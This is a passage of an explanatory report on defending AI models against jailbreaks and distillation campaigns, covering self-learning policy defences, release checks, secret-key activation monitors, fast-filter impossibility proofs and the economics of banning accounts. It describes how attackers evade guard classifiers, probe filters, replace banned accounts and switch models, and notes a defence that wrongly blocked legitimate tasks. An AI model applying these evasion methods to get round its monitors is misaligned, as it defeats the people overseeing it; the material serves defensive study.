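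### Self-Evolving Defense

A defence can also learn from attacks without retraining a classifier. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules in plain language and gives the relevant ones to the model with each new task. The system was designed for agents, which use tools as well as answering questions.

1. After each task, a judge model reads the whole transcript and decides whether the agent did something harmful.
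2. If so, a language model writes a policy that describes when the rule applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
3. The software places the policy in a tree, where general rules sit above specific ones. It merges duplicates and writes broader rules to cover related cases.
4. When a new task arrives, the software finds up to three policies with similar content and adds them to the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them.

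A new policy can take effect on the next task. Le and colleagues tested the system against two programs that rewrite jailbreaks in response to the agent's answers. They compared it with four defences that don't learn from the agent's own failures. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model and attack program | No defence | Best of the four other defences | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
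| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The system performed best in every row, but its lead was large mainly on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the easiest of the three models to attack. On the other two, three of the four leads were under four percentage points, and the smallest may be due to chance. Providers whose models already resist most attacks will probably benefit less than the headline results suggest.

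On DeepSeek V4 Flash, showing the agent only records of past attacks reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning the records into general policies lowered it to 28.1%, and organising the policies into a tree lowered it to 17.8%.

Like Rapid Response, the system learns only from detected attacks. The judge in these experiments was the same model as the agent, so a jailbreak that got past both would add no policy to the library. The library also starts empty, and many of the successful attacks came early, before it held useful policies.

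The judge's mistakes can spread to later tasks. Some legitimate tasks included a step that looked criminal, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labeled these tasks harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate ones. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent's score fell from 66.9% with no policies to 64.7% with a fixed policy library, and to 63.1% when the system kept learning.

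Le and colleagues also measured how much protection a provider loses by freezing the library. In a run against GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence. A library frozen after the first 100 attack goals reduced this to 13.4%, and one that kept updating reduced it to 9.4%. The frozen library therefore provided most of the benefit, which suggests that a provider can take time to check new rules before using them.

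### A checked release procedure

Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid-response system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulation all at once. A provider can ease this trade-off by having software prepare updates quickly and checking them before they reach customers.

The first check limits how much any one source can contribute. If no source may supply more than 0.1% of a 6,000-example training set, each can supply at most six examples, or two jailbreaks with three variants each. An attacker would then need nine sources to plant 18 corrupted jailbreaks. Accounts that share a payment card should count as one source, and so should datasets from the same uploader. Sangfor's staff also confirm every new threat themselves, a step Ming and colleagues kept partly to make the loop harder to poison.

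The generator should resist prompt injection and have no tools or access to the labels. A separate model should then read each variant without the original prompt and decide whether it is an attack. This check ought to reject an ordinary law question labelled as a jailbreak, though it wasn't among the defences Huang and colleagues tested. Sangfor already checks its examples in a similar way.

Next, the provider tests the new version on frozen sets of attacks and harmless prompts that the loop can't add to. It should report results separately for each subject, format and type of customer, since an average can hide the fact that one group is being blocked. Sangfor releases a classifier only if its F1 score is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. That limit compares each version only with the one before, so a score could fall by 0.30 over six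 updates. Sangfor's score on the oldest threat stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, but also comparing each version with a fixed early score would rule out such a decline. Frozen tests also help against gradual corruption, such as the slow ramps that distorted Khilar's anomaly thresholds.

The new version then runs on live traffic alongside the old one, which still decides what to block. The software records where the two disagree, and staff read a sample of the requests that only the new version would block. If the update adds no blocks across 30,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, the provider can be about 95% confident that it wrongly blocks fewer than one in 10,000 such requests.

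Finally, the provider keeps the old version ready to restore. Sangfor retrains from the same base model each time instead of adjusting the latest classifier, so staff can discard a bad round without it affecting later ones. As with blocklist entries, staff should record the source of each example or policy so that they can remove a saboteur's contributions.

Staff can't wait for all this when a jailbreak is dangerous, so they need a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, however widely it circulates.

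If the teapot jailbreak is severe, the provider can add a rule the same day that blocks the exact phrase and expires after seven days, while the retrained classifier is being checked. The teacher may get a few refusals that week, but no one has to remember to delete the rule.

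## How attackers adapt to being blocked

Two days after the provider suspended the 40 chess accounts, the operator returned with 15 new ones and replaced the template with bedtime stories. Other operators move to a different model, or study each block to work out what gave them away. Blocking deters operators only if adapting is more trouble than the answers are worth to them.

### Changing the wording

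How well rewording works depends on how much the new prompts resemble the old ones. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 kinds of jailbreak on nine models, using 160 questions that providers' policies forbid. It then added eight defences, including guard classifiers and a filter for improbable text. The table shows average success rates for six of the attacks.

| Attack | How it produces prompts | No added defence | All eight defences |
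|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Someone copies a popular public jailbreak | 62% | 0% |
| LAA | Software varies a handwritten jailbreak | 87% | 0% |
| GCG | Software searches for a string of characters to add | 57% | 2% |
| PAIR | A language model revises the prompt after each reply | 64% | 16% |
| TAP | A language model explores several revisions at once | 65% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Software substitutes harmless-looking words | 63% | 36% |

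Attacks that started from a known jailbreak almost stopped working, even LAA, which had been the most successful. The prompts in these attacks are so alike that one small classifier alone stopped nearly all of them. Even with no added defence, some models had apparently learned to recognise the best-known prompts. Llama 3, for example, answered 39% of the questions when they were asked plainly, but none when the AIM prompt was added.

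PAIR and TAP, which learn from the model's replies, still succeeded more than 15% of the time. GCG also uses feedback, but it fell to 2% because the filter for improbable text stopped most of its prompts. DrAttack uses no feedback and did best, so feedback alone doesn't explain which attacks survived. Chu and colleagues attribute the survival to prompts that are varied and read like natural language, which gives a filter no common pattern to match.

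The percentages are a poor guide to current models because the models tested were old. The newest was DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and the others included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The models answered 42% of the questions without any jailbreak, because many were about mild topics such as political campaigning. Some of the remaining successes were probably on questions that there was little reason to block.

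The test also did not include bans. Programs such as PAIR could revise a prompt up to 50 times for each question, and a provider that compares refused prompts across accounts might notice such a program well before the fiftieth attempt. But defences usually look better in their developers' own tests than against an attacker who studies them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

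### Why a fast filter can't catch everything

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter can catch every harmful prompt if it runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. Anyone can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a fixed amount of computing time, even with more computers.

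Suppose a harmful request is locked inside a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve. A model that can spend a minute on each prompt could read the request, but a filter that has only one second would see random data. The proof also disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt, so the filter can't catch it by rejecting everything that looks random.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof.
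- The filter is much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter that needed as much computing as the model would roughly double the cost of every answer.
- The filter has no access to the model's internal workings while it is in use.
- Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The model opens the puzzle and obeys the message. Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to do this, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived.

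A provider doesn't have to work under all these restrictions, because it can read its own model's internal states and check the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is easy when harmful ones are easy to recognise, but they prove a separate limit for answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan with a concealed effect. The provider can also check the account's payment card, which a puzzle in the prompt can't disguise. The theorem is a good reason not to depend on one fast prompt filter, but it doesn't show how often real filters fail.

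In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematics. Adding a guardrail after each attack doesn't avoid the problem, because the larger set is still finite. However, the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a prompt that works. Vassilev aims to make that search cost more than attackers can afford, through constant testing and updates, and to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

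### Replacing banned accounts

Attackers can often get new accounts more easily than they can reword their prompts. In February 2026, Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks replace each account that a provider bans. Banning 100 of those accounts would have reduced the network's capacity by about 0.5% until the replacements arrived.

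Losing a whole pool of accounts may not stop an operator either. Anthropic attributed its largest distillation case to Alibaba, which first used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections through home networks. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also served DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Alibaba probably bought access from a reseller and didn't have to open the new accounts itself.

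Official warnings don't seem to have worked any better. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports Anthropic's claim that the campaign continued after the White House warned foreign companies about distillation in an April 2026 memo.

Google has seen similar methods among hacking groups it links to China. One tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts, gets through the CAPTCHA and text-message checks, and then cancels the subscription. Another used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so a ban by one company would leave the others available. Google suggests that providers study the network data of services that pool accounts. Doing so could expose many accounts at once, but some of these services have legitimate customers.

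Anthropic mainly responds by acting against the whole organisation behind the accounts, but gathering the evidence takes time. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. At that rate, each extra day of investigation would have given Alibaba nearly 3 million more answers.

Anthropic also requires identity checks from some accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those that fail. Individuals must show a physical government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes occasional requests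 for government ID too.

These checks stop an attacker who has only a disposable email address, but an attacker can pay real people to verify accounts, and a registered shell company might pass the business check. An attacker who steals a verified account avoids the checks altogether. SecurityBrief, citing a Google report, writes that average underground prices for AI account credentials have more than doubled this year as demand has risen. Higher prices make each ban more expensive for attackers who buy replacement accounts, but they also give thieves more reason to steal accounts from legitimate users.

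### Moving to another model

An operator who can't get past one model's safeguards may switch to a model with weaker ones. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the attempts less effective. Employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. They used the other company's model to solve hacking exercises and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its solutions.

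Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu still obtained training material. Whether the block reduced the overall harm depends on how much worse that material was, which Anthropic does not report.

An operator whose software can already send requests to several models can switch between them with little work. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. It was responding to a better target rather than a ban, but an operator could switch just as quickly after being blocked. Warnings between companies could then arrive too late.

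Some users move to wherever the provider keeps the fewest records. Anthropic reports that researchers linked to foreign states used relays, switched between models and abused zero-retention arrangements to reach Claude. Some customers with zero retention therefore pose a risk, even though providers approve them first.

A provider can respond by protecting its older models as well as its newest one. But Anthropic sends some flagged requests to older models so that honest users still get an answer. If those models had equally strict safeguards, a biologist whose request was wrongly flagged might get no answer from any of them. A provider would do better to compare the models task by task and tighten the older model's safeguards only where it would give an attacker nearly as much help as the new one.

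### What attackers learn from a block

An attacker who knows what caused a block can change just that part of the method. Suppose any one of 16 features of a prompt might have triggered a filter. If the provider names the feature in the error message, the attacker immediately knows what to change. If the provider reports only that the filter blocked the prompt, the attacker can find the feature in about four well-chosen tests, because each test has two possible outcomes (2⁴ = 16). If the provider suspends the account a week later, after 350 prompts, the attacker can't tell which prompt was responsible, or whether the provider acted on the payment card instead.

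Anthropic describes a company that ran more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. Google reported a case in which an attacker appeared to learn from the model's response which pretext worked, then reused it for phishing and other hacking tasks.

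The company that ran 12,000 tests could read the answers, so vague messages couldn't have hidden its successes. But the provider's log contained the same results, and staff could have blocked the successful techniques before the larger campaign began if they had noticed the tests in time. An unusual series of failures is therefore worth investigating even when the filter seems to be working.

A provider can reveal less to attackers by giving the same general message for every block. This mainly hurts honest users, who can't tell whether to reword a question, apply for verified access or appeal. The provider can instead name only the broad rule behind the block, which gives users enough information to appeal but reveals much less to attackers than naming the blocklist entry would.

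Delaying a ban reveals even less to the operator and gives staff time to find the operator's other accounts, but it also lets the campaign continue. In the chess campaign, waiting a week to suspend the first 40 accounts would give the operator another 14,000 explanations. That may be acceptable if the delay exposes a second pool of accounts. It would be wrong to delay when the operator is using a stolen key, because the key's owner is paying for the misuse, or when the operator is asking questions about a weapon.

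The provider can refuse a dangerous request immediately, with a general explanation, and suspend the account later together with others from the same campaign. The attacker can still learn from the refusal, but the timing of the ban doesn't show how the provider linked the accounts.

### Detection with a secret key

Attackers can also practise where the provider can't see them. Many companies use guard classifiers that anyone can download. An attacker can run a copy on their own computer, revise a prompt until the copy misses it, and then send only the finished version. Every company that uses the same classifier with the same settings will probably miss it too.

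In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) made part of their detector secret to try to stop attackers from adapting to it. Their method uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer.

1. The provider uses a secret key to choose a random direction in the space of activations.
2. It trains the model so that harmful answers move the activations towards that direction and harmless answers move them away. The training also keeps the model's answers close to what they were before.
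3. For each new answer, software measures how closely the activations point in the secret direction and gives more weight to later parts of the answer.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The provider sets the threshold so that about 1% of harmless answers exceed it.

An attacker who knows how the monitor works can build a copy with a different key, but a prompt that evades the copy may still trigger the original. The two keys give different random directions in the model's activation space, which has thousands of dimensions, so the directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The monitor needs little extra computing because the model calculates the activations anyway.

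Aremu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreaks by changing and recombining them. The ordinary version aimed only to get a harmful answer, while the adaptive version also refined its jailbreaks against a substitute for the detector. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

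| Monitor | Ordinary AutoDAN | Adaptive AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, a public guard classifier | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, a public guard classifier | 88% | 79% |
| A detector trained on activations, without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The paper emphasises the 37%, which is less than half the next-best monitor's rate. But practising against the wrong key made the attack less successful than not practising, so an attacker would do better with the ordinary version, which the watermark missed 68% of the time. It is fairer to conclude that the secret key removes the benefit of practising on a copy, but most harmful answers from this attack still go undetected.

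Practising against detectors with several different keys didn't help the attacker much either. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, only 16 got past four practice detectors, and six of those also got past a fifth whose key the attacker didn't know.

The extra training slightly lowered the model's scores, by 2.2 percentage points on a coding test and 1.7 on school maths problems, and hardly changed its score on a test of general reasoning. This loss would affect all of a provider's customers.

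The method also assumes that the attacker never learns whether the detector raised an alarm. If the provider refuses an answer or bans an account immediately after an alarm, the attacker can test prompts against the real detector and no longer needs a copy of it. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can do this. A secret key therefore works best when the provider waits before acting on an alarm, so it is better suited to finding campaigns than to stopping a single dangerous answer.

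Secrecy also has a downside for honest users. Aremu and colleagues warn that a provider could use a hidden detector to enforce policies that its users would contest if they knew about them. The provider can publish its policies and offer appeals while keeping the key secret, but outsiders would struggle to check what the detector actually flags.

### When blocking deters an operator

A simple calculation shows when it stops being worthwhile to replace banned accounts:

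profit per account = n × v − a

The operator loses money on each account if n < a ÷ v, where a is the price of a new account, n is the number of useful queries the operator sends from it before the provider bans it, and v is the value of each answer minus the price of the query.

Suppose a new chess account costs $6 and each explanation is worth one cent. The operator needs 600 explanations to break even, which takes 12 days at 50 a day. The 15 storytelling accounts lasted about eight days. At that rate, each collected 400 explanations, worth $4, so the operator lost $2 per account. If the provider had waited another week to ban them together with other accounts, each would have made $1.50 in profit.

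The provider can change other things besides how quickly it bans accounts. These invented figures show how long each chess account would have to last to break even.

| Provider's measure | Price of an account | Value of an answer | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | 1 cent | 12 |
| Identity checks | $30 | 1 cent | 60 |
| Answers less useful for training | $6 | 0.5 cents | 24 |
| Both | $30 | 0.5 cents | 120 |

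With both measures, even a twelve-week throttling experiment would finish before the accounts paid for themselves. An operator who disguises accounts by making half of each one's traffic ordinary prompts needs twice as long to break even, so the disguise is profitable only if it keeps the accounts open long enough to make up for the delay.

Anthropic has tried to make Claude's answers less valuable to distillers by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. Some companies found ways to recover the original. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of making Claude reveal its full reasoning. Such measures can also make a model less useful to honest developers, who may want to read its reasoning or edit a conversation.

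In real campaigns, n varies a lot. The last column of this table assumes that an account costs $10 and that the provider bans it at the end of the period counted.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Account cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 18 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 | 3.7 cents |
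| Alibaba, April to June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 1,150 | 0.9 cents |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 0.4 cents |

At the same price per account, Moonshot would have paid about 50 times as much per exchange as Zhipu because it kept each account's traffic inconspicuously low. If some accounts lasted longer than the periods counted, the true costs were lower.

The calculation leaves out some reasons an operator might continue. Accounts in a reserve pool are already paid for, so the operator loses nothing by using them after a ban. A proxy network can recover the price of an account from its other customers. An operator may also leave a provider while an account there is still profitable, if a rival's model offers more. A fall in attack traffic therefore doesn't prove that the provider's bans made the campaign unprofitable.

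The price of an account matters little to an attacker when one answer is worth a great deal. An extortionist who expects a large ransom, or someone who needs a single missing step for a weapon, would willingly lose a $30 account to get that answer. The provider has to block the answer to requests like these, because banning the account afterwards is too late.
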